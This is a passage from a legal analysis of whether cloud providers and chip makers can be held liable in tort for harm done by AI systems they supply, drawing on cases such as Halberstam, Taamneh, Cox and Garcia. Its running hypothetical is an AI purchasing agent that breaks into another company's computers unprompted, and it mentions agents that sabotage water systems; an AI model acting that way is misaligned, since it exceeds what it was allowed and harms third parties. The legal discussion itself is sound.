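The free email provider dealt with Claude for a few minutes, but a cloud company may run a customer's system on its own machines for years. In the purchasing-agent example, the agent ran in the cloud company's data centre when it broke into the injured company's computers, and the cloud company could have stopped it by closing one account. The injured company could argue that the cloud company helped its customer do wrong, which lawyers call aiding and abetting, or that it was careless to let the customer carry on.

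### What counts as helping

To win an aiding and abetting claim, a plaintiff generally must prove that someone else committed a wrong, that the defendant actually knew about it, and that the defendant gave the wrongdoer substantial assistance. The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1983.

Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Halberstam's estate sued Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, who had lived with him for five years. She wasn't at the scene, and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing. But Welch had no job, went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewellery, and he melted down some of the gold and silver in a furnace in their garage. Hamilton kept the accounts, had the buyers write cheques to her and falsified her tax returns at his direction. The court held her liable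 for Halberstam's death because she had helped Welch while knowing that he was committing some kind of property crime, and violence is a foreseeable risk of such crimes.

To decide whether her help was substantial, the court weighed the kind of act she assisted, how much help she gave, whether she was present, her relationship to Welch, her state of mind and how long the help lasted.

Some of the most useful cases on knowledge involve banks whose customers were running frauds. Banks are a fairly close comparison for cloud companies, since they also keep detailed records on customers whose purposes they may not know. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia* that it isn't enough that the defendant ignored warning signs, such as unusual account activity, or should have known of the fraud. Some claims against banks have survived, however. One plaintiff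 could proceed against Wells Fargo because the bank's own fraud investigator had looked into the accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on.

By that standard, a cloud company probably doesn't know of any wrong when its automated system flags strange traffic, but it may well know once a member of its security team has examined the traffic and written a report.

The purchasing agent raises a more basic difficulty, because the plaintiff must identify a wrongdoer whom the cloud company helped. The agent is not a legal person, and nobody told it to break in. The plaintiff could argue that the deployer or the fine-tuner was careless, but would have to show that the cloud company knew about the carelessness (for example, that the customer kept running the agent after it had broken into other systems). The claim makes much more sense when a criminal rents the computers and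 tells an agent to hack somebody.

### Services that anyone can use

A supplier of a standard service usually isn't an accomplice, even when someone has clearly committed a crime. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, earned advertising revenue from its posts and did too little to remove them.

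The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. The companies had treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users, and the complaint didn't allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack. Their algorithms recommended ISIS videos to people likely to watch them, but they recommended all other videos the same way. The Court compared the platforms to mobile phones, which criminals use to arrange drug deals. Phone companies aren't normally said to aid and abet those deals, even if conference calling makes them easier.

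The family complained mainly that the companies had failed to act, and courts seldom treat a failure to act as aiding and abetting. The Court also treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale. If the defendant gave only remote help, the plaintiff needs strong evidence that it meant the wrong to succeed. If the help was direct and extraordinary, a court can infer that intent more readily. According to Lawfare, lower courts had been applying the *Halberstam* factors to terrorism cases for seven years before this decision. The Court told them to adapt the factors in light of their purpose, which is to identify people who consciously took part in a wrong.

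Renting out computers looks like a routine service too, since anyone with a credit card can rent a server and a hacker pays the same price as any other customer. But the Court left room for exceptions, including suppliers that provide a routine service in an unusual way and suppliers whose goods are so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to helping with a foreseeable attack. A plaintiff might try to fit a cloud company into either category in the rare case where it had built a special cluster of several thousand AI processors for a customer it knew to be malicious.

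### A morphine seller, gun makers and an internet company

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied similar principles to guns. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they knew some dealers were illegally selling to people who supplied Mexican drug cartels and kept supplying those dealers. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico needed to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the illegal sales.

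The Court, again unanimous, found the complaint inadequate. Mexico hadn't named the rogue dealers or identified any particular illegal sale that a manufacturer had assisted. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to believe that manufacturers or distributors usually found out which dealers were breaking the law. The manufacturers could have imposed stricter rules on their dealers, but failing to do so was only indifference.

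The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. The average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times the average physician's needs. It also gave him special discounts, pressed him to buy, and kept selling after the federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that doctors were using it as a source for illegal sales. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction.

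A cloud company knows its direct customers much better than a gun maker knows a dealer two steps down the chain, so a plaintiff who can point to one account and one attack avoids some of Mexico's problems. But the Court also doubted that knowingly selling to a lawbreaker could ever be enough for liability if the seller offered everybody else the same terms. The pharmacy had gone further by encouraging the doctor to buy more. For a cloud company, the equivalent might be a salesperson who knows that a customer is running a fraud and offers a discount on extra processors so that the fraud can grow. When the customer is itself a supplier, as a fine-tuner is, and the wrongdoer is one of its clients, the cloud company is in roughly the gun makers' position.

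Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, had more specific information than the gun makers. Over roughly two years, a company working for music copyright owners sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used to pirate songs. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. It ended only 32 subscriptions for piracy but hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

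In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) rejected the basis for that award. The Court held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service with no other substantial use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to prevent it isn't enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, concluded that the majority had seemingly rejected a looser test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a provider was liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

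Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. She would have applied ordinary aiding and abetting law, under which a court can sometimes infer intention from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody can be liable for the shooting even without wanting anyone to get hurt. Sotomayor thought Cox was not liable because each notice identified only an internet connection, so Cox could not know whether the pirate was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

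A cloud company could rarely use that excuse, because it usually knows which customer is renting which server. If its security team confirms that one customer's servers are attacking a hospital, it knows which account to close. Under Sotomayor's approach, a court might infer that the company meant to help if it kept the account open. Under the majority's approach, the company would probably not be liable unless it had encouraged the attack or its service had little use besides such attacks.

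None of these decisions binds a state court applying its own tort law. *Taamneh* interprets an antiterrorism statute, *Smith & Wesson* a statute about guns, and *Cox* copyright law. Justice Jackson wrote separately in *Taamneh* that its general principles "do not necessarily translate to other contexts". Still, *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* draw on long-standing ideas about complicity, and the judge in *Garcia* cited *Taamneh* when applying Florida law. A cloud company that only rented out computers would probably defeat an aiding and abetting claim in most states.

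### Google and Character.AI

Megan Garcia alleges in her complaint that Google did much more than rent out computers. According to the complaint, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while working at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. The two men began work on their start-up, Character.AI, before they left Google that November. Garcia also alleges, without claiming direct knowledge, that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google".

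Character Technologies launched its chatbots on the web almost a year later. In May 2023 it became a Google Cloud customer, which gave it access to graphics processors and to TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Google received the convertible note in exchange and gave it up in the licensing deal of August 2024, when it also hired several other key employees.

Sewell Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, a month before the cloud deal, and died in February 2024. The licence came six months after his death, so it can't have contributed to it, though it's some evidence of how close the two companies were. The cloud services ran for most of the time he was using the app.

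Garcia's first theory was that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. Google replied that the product contained none of its proprietary parts and that it hadn't helped to integrate any. The court partly agreed, saying that Google wouldn't have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. The judge compared Google in that case to a brand-name drug company, which isn't a component supplier just because a generic manufacturer copies its label. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the chatbot's design, and the court accepted this as enough at that stage.

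The court relied on the cloud services in deciding whether Google had helped to integrate its models. According to the complaint, these services were necessary to build and maintain the chatbot, which "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors. This is the weakest part of the ruling. Every AI company needs processors and electricity, so the fact that a service was necessary is little evidence of who designed the product. The furnace in *Kellar* was presumably necessary to its buyer's business, and the furnace maker still won. The cloud services probably wouldn't have been enough without the claim that Google had built the model.

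Garcia had to allege that the model was defective because it imitated a human being, and that this defect caused her son's death. A post on Eric Goldman's blog therefore seems too pessimistic in suggesting that, under the decision, any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for whatever harm their products do.

Her second theory was aiding and abetting. Google argued that this theory could not apply to a claim about a defective product, because strict product liability doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the defect. The court disagreed. A manufacturer can be liable without knowing its product is defective, but an outsider who knows about the defect and helps distribute the product can be an accomplice. This matters for AI suppliers generally, because many claims against their customers will be about defective systems rather than deliberate wrongs.

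The court found the allegations of knowledge sufficient because Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models and reported on them internally. On assistance, it distinguished *Taamneh* because anyone could open a Twitter account, whereas Google allegedly offered these services only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. The amount and duration of the help and the close relationship between the companies also counted against Google.

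A court might be more sceptical of this reasoning now. *Garcia* came two weeks before *Smith & Wesson* and ten months before *Cox*. The majority in *Cox* also asked whether the defendant had tailored its service, but it treated a service as tailored to infringement only if it had no other substantial use. A cluster of processors that a cloud company sets up specially for one chatbot maker could run a weather model just as well. If judges outside copyright law borrow this stricter meaning, custom engineering alone won't make a cloud company an accomplice.

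The allegations might also have failed at trial. The court had to assume they were true and hadn't seen any evidence from Google. As Eric Goldman's blog pointed out, Google might have addressed the 2021 concerns afterwards, or believed that Character Technologies had, and either would undermine the inference that Google knew the app was defective. Knowing that an unreleased model had problems in 2021 also isn't quite the same as knowing that another company's app was dangerous in 2023. Because the case settled, no court will resolve these questions.

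The Garcia order is a poor guide to negligence by cloud companies. Google objected that five of Garcia's eight claims against it treated all the defendants as one entity, but the court allowed this. It reasoned that "Defendants" owed a duty because they had created a risk by releasing the app and could control that risk, without considering separately what Google could control. Character Technologies released the app, so a court would need a different argument to find that an ordinary cloud company owed a duty.

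### The estate's claim against Microsoft

Microsoft is in a somewhat similar position to Google, as a cloud supplier to OpenAI and one of its investors. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued Microsoft, OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The estate alleges that ChatGPT created an artificial reality for Soelberg in which his mother was an enemy. It describes the case as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

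Fortune (2025) reported that the estate accuses Microsoft of approving a riskier version of ChatGPT in 2024 although it knew that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. The accusation concerns Microsoft's alleged part in the decision to release the model and has little to do with renting out computers. If this is true, a court could judge Microsoft's own carelessness without treating it as an accomplice. A cloud company that has no say over its customers' releases couldn't face the same claim. Negotiating the right to review a partner's models before release gives a cloud company some protection against a dangerous launch, but a plaintiff can later criticise the decisions it makes in those reviews.

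### A plain rental and a close partner

Comparing the *Halberstam* factors across three relationships makes it easier to see why Google had more to worry about than most cloud companies.

| Factor | Hamilton and the burglar | Ordinary cloud rental | Google, as Garcia alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act assisted | Burglary | Usually a lawful business | Distribution of a defective chatbot |
| Amount of help | Kept the accounts and laundered the proceeds | Standard servers at a standard price | Processors the app couldn't run without, plus technology for its design |
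| Presence | Absent | Machines run the system, but staff aren't watching | Machines ran the app while Setzer used it |
| Relationship | Lived with him | Arm's length | Former employer, supplier and holder of a convertible note |
| State of mind | Knew he was committing property crimes | Usually knows nothing specific | Had internal research on the model's dangers |
| Duration | Five years | As long as the customer pays | From May 2023 until after the death |

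Holding equity doesn't make a company an accomplice. Google argued that its role as an investor and service provider couldn't support the claim, which would be a good argument for a company that only invested. A shareholder wants the business to make money, which is different from wanting it to hurt people. Equity matters more as a source of information. A company with a large stake may receive safety reports or attend board meetings, and a plaintiff can use what the company learned to prove actual knowledge. A cloud company with 50,000 ordinary customers doesn't have that access to them.

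Custom work can have the same effect. Engineers who spend three months tuning a cluster for one customer's model will probably find out what the model is for. If they also learn that the model keeps breaking into other systems and they continue to improve its performance, the plaintiff has a decent case on both knowledge and assistance. Without that knowledge, they have only provided an ordinary service.

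### Whether a cloud company must protect strangers

Negligence seems easier to prove, because the plaintiff needs to show only that a careful company would have discovered the problem and acted. But duty is hard to establish, because American law usually doesn't make one person liable for failing to stop another from causing harm unless the defendant has a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim.

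The cloud company would say that it merely failed to stop its customer. The plaintiff would reply that the company ran the harmful program on its own machines and charged for it. Both descriptions are accurate, so a judge would probably consider how practical it would be to require cloud companies to stop such customers.

One of the closest precedents favours the cloud company. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), college athletes who had been secretly filmed in locker rooms sued the companies hosting the websites that sold the videos. A federal appeals court ruled for the hosts, finding that their services weren't culpable assistance and that the athletes hadn't identified any state law requiring hosts to protect strangers. The Supreme Court cited the decision with approval in *Taamneh* and noted that the family had found no case holding a communications company liable merely for failing to block criminals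 it knew about. It accepted that such a duty might exist in some situations but didn't decide when.

Florida's rule helps a plaintiff more, because someone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk owes a duty if they can control it. A cloud company has control in the sense that it can cut off the customer's service, but it is much more doubtful that the company creates the risk. It also can't use its control sensibly unless it knows that something is wrong.

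### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows who pays the bill, which machines the customer rents, how heavily the customer uses them and how much data goes in and out. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that such non-confidential information, most of which cloud companies already have, can reveal how much computing a job used and what type of job it was. For example, a cloud company could tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one. The paper proposes that cloud companies help governments by keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules.

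This would help a regulator find a company that was secretly training a very powerful model, but it would be much less useful to the victim of the purchasing agent. The agent might need only a small share of one server, and its computing load would look much the same whether it was breaking into a network or ordering printer paper. Network traffic would be a better clue, because thousands of failed logins to the same outside computer look suspicious even if nobody reads the contents of the traffic. But an agent that found a valid password and used it once might produce no suspicious traffic.

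To do better, the cloud company would have to read what the agent was writing, and its customers would have good reasons to object. The same servers hold medical records, legal advice and private messages. Customers that train models also treat their methods as trade secrets, and the cloud company may be a competitor, as Google is when it rents computers to companies whose models compete with Gemini. Some customers encrypt their data so that the cloud company can't read it. Hospitals and banks have strong reasons to do this, and a duty to inspect content would conflict with it.

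A judge who took these objections seriously would still have to consider some narrower duties. The least intrusive is checking who the customer is. This wouldn't have helped in the purchasing-agent example, since the deployer is a legitimate business that would pass any check. Identity checks would do more against a criminal who rents servers with a stolen credit card, and they would help the victim find out whom to sue. Legislation requires American banks to verify their customers. A legislature could impose something similar on cloud companies, but a court is unlikely to invent such a programme in a damages case.

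### After the cloud company receives a warning

The claim becomes much stronger once someone has complained. Suppose the injured company's engineers notice the break-in on a Monday, trace it to one of the cloud company's IP addresses and email the evidence to its abuse desk. By then the agent has done $10 million of damage. Nobody reads the email until Friday, after the agent has done another $30 million.

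The cloud company had a specific complaint, the customer's name and phone number, and network records that let it check the complaint in minutes without reading anyone's files. If a court ever recognises a duty to strangers, these facts would make it easiest to do so. Even then, the cloud company should pay for at most the $30 million, since nothing it did after Monday could have prevented the earlier loss.

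A cloud company might take on a duty of care by running an abuse desk. Someone who offers to protect others, and does it carelessly, can be liable to people who relied on the offer. If the desk's automatic reply promised an investigation within an hour, and the injured company therefore left its own servers connected, the cloud company would have trouble arguing that it had taken on no responsibility. A cloud company could avoid this liability by promising less, but that wouldn't make anyone safer.

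A cloud provider can also do harm by acting too quickly. Security firms use rented servers to attack their clients' systems with permission, which looks like a crime from outside. A competitor could send a false complaint. Closing the account might also shut down a hospital's appointment system that runs on it. A careful provider would probably cut the suspicious server off from the internet, leave the data alone and phone the customer.

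Cox warned subscribers after a second notice of piracy, suspended service after further notices and considered ending the subscription after 13. According to Cox, this ended 98 percent of the piracy that the notices identified. Waiting for 13 notices is reasonable for pirated songs but would be absurd for a break-in that is still going on, so a duty to respond would have to vary with the danger, as reasonable care usually does.

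The law of aiding and abetting can discourage cloud companies from investigating complaints. Because it requires actual knowledge, a company that investigates thoroughly creates evidence against itself, while one that deletes complaints unread can plead ignorance. Negligence law would partly correct this, since a plaintiff can fault a company for not looking, but only in states where the company owes a duty of care.

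### Section 230 as a defence

Cloud companies would probably also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from many claims over what other people post. It bars courts from treating the provider of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The statute's definition of such a service includes those that let multiple users access a server, so a cloud company could plausibly qualify. A cloud company is also in a better position than a chatbot's developer, because it only supplied the machines on which the developer's own model composed the harmful words.

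If a customer's chatbot spreads a false rumour about a shopkeeper, a suit against the cloud company would treat the company as the rumour's publisher, and Section 230 would probably defeat the claim. A court could reasonably go either way on the purchasing agent's break-in. The commands the agent sent were literally information, but the injured company isn't complaining that anybody published them. The cloud company could answer that the claim still blames it for not blocking a customer's messages, which is close to what Section 230 forbids.

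A cloud provider that works closely with its customer has less protection under Section 230, which doesn't shield a company from claims over information it helped to develop. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that Google had helped to build the model, so Google would have had trouble arguing that the chatbot's messages came entirely from someone else. The defendants instead relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app wasn't a product.

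The Supreme Court could have clarified Section 230 in 2023, in a companion case to *Taamneh*. It left the statute's scope undecided, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) noted, and ruled for the platforms under aiding and abetting law.

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, but Congress separately protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A legislature could offer cloud companies similar terms, so that a company that checks credible reports of hacking and acts on them would be safe from suits by the victims. In *Cox*, however, Sotomayor argued that internet providers no longer have any reason to meet the conditions, because the majority had made them safe whether or not they did. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the protection would have no effect from then on. Cloud companies would likewise have no reason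 to meet the conditions for protection if courts decide that they owe strangers no duty.

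## Chip makers: the duties of a distant supplier of general-purpose goods

A cloud company can close a customer's account once it learns that the customer's agent is breaking into other people's computers, but a chip maker usually has no account to close. In the purchasing-agent example, the chip maker sold the processors months or years earlier, perhaps to a server manufacturer that then sold them to the cloud company, and it never dealt with the deployer. The processors worked as intended, multiplying large tables of numbers very quickly.

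This makes the chip maker look like the company in the supply chain that is safest from liability. The same processors also run weather forecasts and drug research, so an order for them reveals little about the buyer's plans. The maker's control normally ends with the sale, and several other companies made their own choices about the model and the agent before the $40 million loss. The foundry is even further removed from the loss, since it built the chips to another company's design.

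A manufacturer can be liable to someone who didn't buy from it directly, as the court held in *MacPherson v. Buick*. But Buick's car had a defective wheel, and nothing was wrong with these processors, so the injured company would need a different argument.

### Duty, defect, causation and other people's crimes

A plaintiff would argue that selling AI processors foreseeably puts strangers at risk and therefore creates a duty of care, but that duty could extend to everyone whom any AI system ever injures. Gun makers faced a similar claim in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which relatives of people shot with illegal handguns argued that the manufacturers should have supervised their distributors and dealers more closely. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed them no such duty. It worried about liability to an enormous group of plaintiffs, and noted that a gun typically passed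 through a distributor, a retailer and often several later owners before the shooting. It might have accepted a narrower duty if the plaintiffs had shown that particular dealers supplied a disproportionate share of the illegal market.

A court would probably be even less willing to impose a general duty on chip makers, because a processor is much further removed from the harm than a gun. It's also hard to say what the maker should have done differently, short of investigating everyone who buys a computer. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by challenging a particular sale to a particular customer.

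A product liability claim would require a defect, and chips can have defects. In January 2024 Trail of Bits, a security company, disclosed that some graphics processors from AMD, Apple and other companies failed to clear part of their memory between programs, so one user of a shared machine could reconstruct another's conversation with a language model. A victim of that flaw would have a fairly ordinary claim against the maker of a faulty component, though purely financial losses would be difficult to recover, as they usually are.

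No such flaw helped the purchasing agent break in. The injured company could argue instead that the chip's design was defective because it lacked a control that would have stopped the break-in, but it would then have to describe a reasonable alternative design. No processor on the market can distinguish a break-in from a purchase order, because the chip processes both as arithmetic.

Causation is also hard to prove. If the maker had refused to supply this cloud company, the agent could have run on a rival's processors or in another data centre, because a single agent needs so little computing power that enough is almost always available. A chip maker can foresee that somebody will eventually do harm with an AI system running on its products, but courts usually require a closer connection. Every later decision by the developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer weakens the connection further.

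When a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, the chip maker can also argue that it isn't responsible for strangers' crimes. That defence doesn't quite fit the case of the purchasing agent, because nobody intended the break-in. The companies that came after the chip maker were at most careless, and courts are less likely to excuse an earlier defendant when a later party was careless than when one committed a crime. The chip maker would therefore mainly argue that it owed no duty and was too far removed from the loss.

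### The fertiliser cases

American courts considered the criminal misuse of a general-purpose product after two bombings in the 1990s. In 1993 terrorists mixed urea, a common fertiliser, with nitric acid to make a van bomb that killed six people at the World Trade Center. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued Arcadian and other fertiliser manufacturers. It argued that they could have foreseen such an attack and could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate.

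In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court held that under New York and New Jersey law, a manufacturer has no duty to prevent a criminal misuse that is entirely foreign to the product's purpose. The court also held that the fertiliser wasn't defective, since it was suitable for farming and the bombers had turned it into an explosive. Finally, it found the bombing too remote from the manufacturers' conduct to satisfy proximate cause.

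Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, alleged that ICI Explosives had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as though it were fertiliser, and that the bombers had bought it from a farm cooperative in Kansas. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court applying Oklahoma law ruled against the victims, treating the bombing as an independent cause that ICI had no reason to expect. The court reasoned that very few people could have carried out the attack because such a bomb was hard to make.

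Both suits failed on motions to dismiss, which is encouraging for chip makers. But the reasoning in *Gaines-Tabb* depends on how rare the crime was, and a chip maker could hardly call AI-driven hacking rare after the break-ins of 2026. *Arcadian* is the better precedent, although a plaintiff could try to distinguish it too. Fertiliser is not meant for making bombs, but a processor running a harmful AI model is being used as advertised. The chip maker would reply that its product is for computing and that any wrongdoing lies in the software. A court would probably accept this, because otherwise computer makers would be answerable for every program run on their machines.

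### Negligent entrustment

The fertiliser companies knew nothing about the bombers, but a supplier that knows more can be liable for negligent entrustment. Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, this applies when a supplier, directly or through someone else, provides a thing to a person it knows or has reason to know is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver.

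Some courts also apply the rule to sales. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had telephoned a gun shop in Missouri and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one two days later, and she killed her father with it the same day. Missouri's highest court allowed the negligent entrustment claim to go forward. By contrast, in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), Connecticut's highest court rejected a similar claim by families of the victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting. They had argued in effect that it was careless to sell that kind of rifle to civilians at all, which isn't the same as supplying a particular person whom the seller has reason to fear. (The court let a separate claim about the rifle's advertising continue.)

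For a plaintiff who can't prove actual knowledge, negligent entrustment is more promising than aiding and abetting, because it requires only reason to know. It also avoids unlimited liability, since it covers only buyers about whom the seller had some warning. If a chip maker sold 2,000 processors directly to a firm after its own compliance staff had reported that the firm's agents sabotage water systems, people who fell ill after the next attack would have a decent claim. The maker couldn't defend itself by pointing to the chips' lawful uses.

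Even then, they would have to show that the firm couldn't have bought or rented processors elsewhere. Section 390 also concerns physical harm, and a court might not extend it to a theft victim's stolen money. The purchasing agent's victim would have no claim on this theory, because the chip maker had never heard of the deployer and nothing suggested that the cloud company was a dangerous customer.

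### The Ukrainian suits over chips in Russian weapons

A current Texas case, *Dmytrivina v. Texas Instruments*, tests several of these arguments against chip makers, though it concerns missiles and drones rather than AI. On 10 December 2025 Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks and their families filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. Each suit concerns a different attack, one of them on a large children's hospital. The plaintiffs' lawyers compared a chip to a weapon's "steering wheel". The plaintiffs allege that middlemen in Iran and China passed the companies' chips to Russia for use in weapons such as the Iskander-M missile, according to HPPR's *Texas companies supplied technology used in Russian missile attacks on Ukraine*.

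The plaintiffs' main complaint is that the companies screened distributors badly and ignored warnings from governments, investigators and journalists about where their products were going. They don't allege that the chips malfunctioned. They also rely on a version of negligent entrustment, arguing that the companies had a duty not to entrust "dangerous instrumentalities to a known violent actor", as Curriden (2025) reported in *Lawsuits*. Intel responded that it had stopped all shipments to Russia and Belarus after the war began and holds its distributors to the export rules.

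The companies moved the suits to federal court within hours, and in May 2026 they asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss them. According to Curriden (2026), *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*, they argued that the plaintiffs hadn't shown whose chips were in the weapons that injured them, or that any breach of export rules had helped Russia to get those chips. Many companies in many countries make chips that investigators have found in Russian weapons, and Russia could buy them legally before the United States tightened its restrictions in 2022. The companies also argued that Texas law doesn't make them responsible for other people's crimes.

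The parties also disputed whether the suit met Texas's two-year deadline. The Ukrainians argued that the companies had concealed their conduct, so nobody could have learned of it before September 2024, and that the war had suspended the deadline.

The defence with the widest consequences was preemption, the argument that federal export law displaces state tort law. Under the U.S. Constitution, a state tort claim fails if it conflicts with federal law, and the argument is especially strong when foreign relations are involved. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions that Congress and the president had chosen. The chip companies likewise argued that a Texas jury shouldn't punish alleged export violations that the federal government might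 prefer to handle differently. The plaintiffs pointed to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which preserves other judicial remedies for violations.

At the hearing on 19 May, described in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026), Robert Julian, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said that the companies had failed to use ordinary care. Fitzwater asked how anyone would know what ordinary care was, and Julian replied, "Expert testimony and common sense." Julian also argued that the companies had themselves promised to protect Ukraine, through an agreement that President Bill Clinton signed in 1994. That argument seems weak, since a government's promise to another country doesn't normally create tort duties for private firms.

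On 1 July Fitzwater rejected the companies' displacement argument but dismissed the case because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged enough to show that the companies' conduct was the cause in fact of their injuries (Curriden, 2026, *Judge*). The ruling let them plead their claims again (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*). They did, and in August the companies moved to dismiss again, arguing that the new version had the same defects. At a hearing on 6 November, the judge seemed hesitant to accept that the companies had a duty to keep their parts out of Russian missiles, and asked what duty Texas law imposed (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*).

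Better evidence from the weapons could help prove causation. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) describes a drone brought down near Kyiv that contained American chips dated March 2026, so Russia can't have bought them legally before 2022. But the date doesn't show that the chips' maker was careless, because a determined smuggler can deceive a careful distributor.

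### What would carry over to AI

A plaintiff in an AI case would find it much easier to identify the chips. A data centre's owner knows which processors it bought, and Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for designing AI chips, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. But the plaintiff would struggle to find misconduct. The Ukrainians can point to export rules that are supposed to keep chips away from Russia's military, whereas a company that sells processors to an American cloud provider ordinarily breaks no rule.

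The physical link between chip and injury is also weaker for an AI plaintiff. The chips in the Dallas suits allegedly travelled inside the weapons and guided them to their targets. The purchasing agent's processors never left the data centre and probably served many other customers the same day. If Fitzwater decides that the companies owed no duty even to people hit by a missile, chip makers will cite the decision in AI cases. A second dismissal for lack of proof about whose chips were in which weapon would help them much less.

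The ruling on displacement is the part most useful to plaintiffs in AI cases, because it suggests that a chip maker can't defeat a lawsuit over an illegal sale by relying on export law. But it comes from a single trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

Breaking an export rule wouldn't automatically make a chip maker liable either. Courts usually treat the breach of a statute as strong evidence of carelessness only if legislators meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from this kind of harm. Export limits on AI chips mainly serve national security. If a maker illegally shipped processors to a foreign company whose purchasing agent then robbed an American business, the breach would show that the maker hadn't looked hard at its customer, but the limits aren't meant to prevent robbery. The case for liability would be much stronger if the buyer worked for a foreign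 military and used the processors to attack American hospitals.

Without tort suits, discouraging careless sales is left to the government. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News. That is a small sum for the semiconductor industry, and plaintiffs could use it to argue that public enforcement isn't enough. A judge might still think Congress should fix the problem by raising the fines.

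### Equipment that its maker can still reach

A lawsuit in New York raises the question of whether a maker is liable when it keeps some control over its product after the sale. In *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, Ukrainian civilians are suing a networking company over radio equipment that Russian forces allegedly used to coordinate drone attacks. Distributors and other intermediaries in Turkey, Kazakhstan and Czechia allegedly kept supplying the equipment to Russia after exports there had effectively become illegal. The claims include negligent entrustment and defective design, according to Legal 500's *Corporate Human Rights Liability In U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* (2026).

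The plaintiffs allege that Ubiquiti received data showing where its devices were operating, and that it sent software updates to devices in Russia and occupied Ukraine for years after the invasion. They say the company could have blocked use in certain areas or disabled the devices remotely, and they cite the deactivation of Russian Starlink satellite terminals as proof that this was feasible.

Legal 500 compares the case with an earlier suit against Caterpillar, the American bulldozer manufacturer. The plaintiffs were several Palestinian families and the parents of Rachel Corrie, an American protester whom an Israeli army bulldozer had killed in Gaza. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2007 because U.S. military aid had paid for the bulldozers, so hearing the case would have required judges to question American foreign policy. The court never decided whether Caterpillar had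 done anything wrong. Legal 500 considers the causal link arguably stronger in that case, because Caterpillar's machines went directly to the army that used them. Ubiquiti's products reached their users less directly, but the allegations about its continuing control have no real equivalent in the Caterpillar case.

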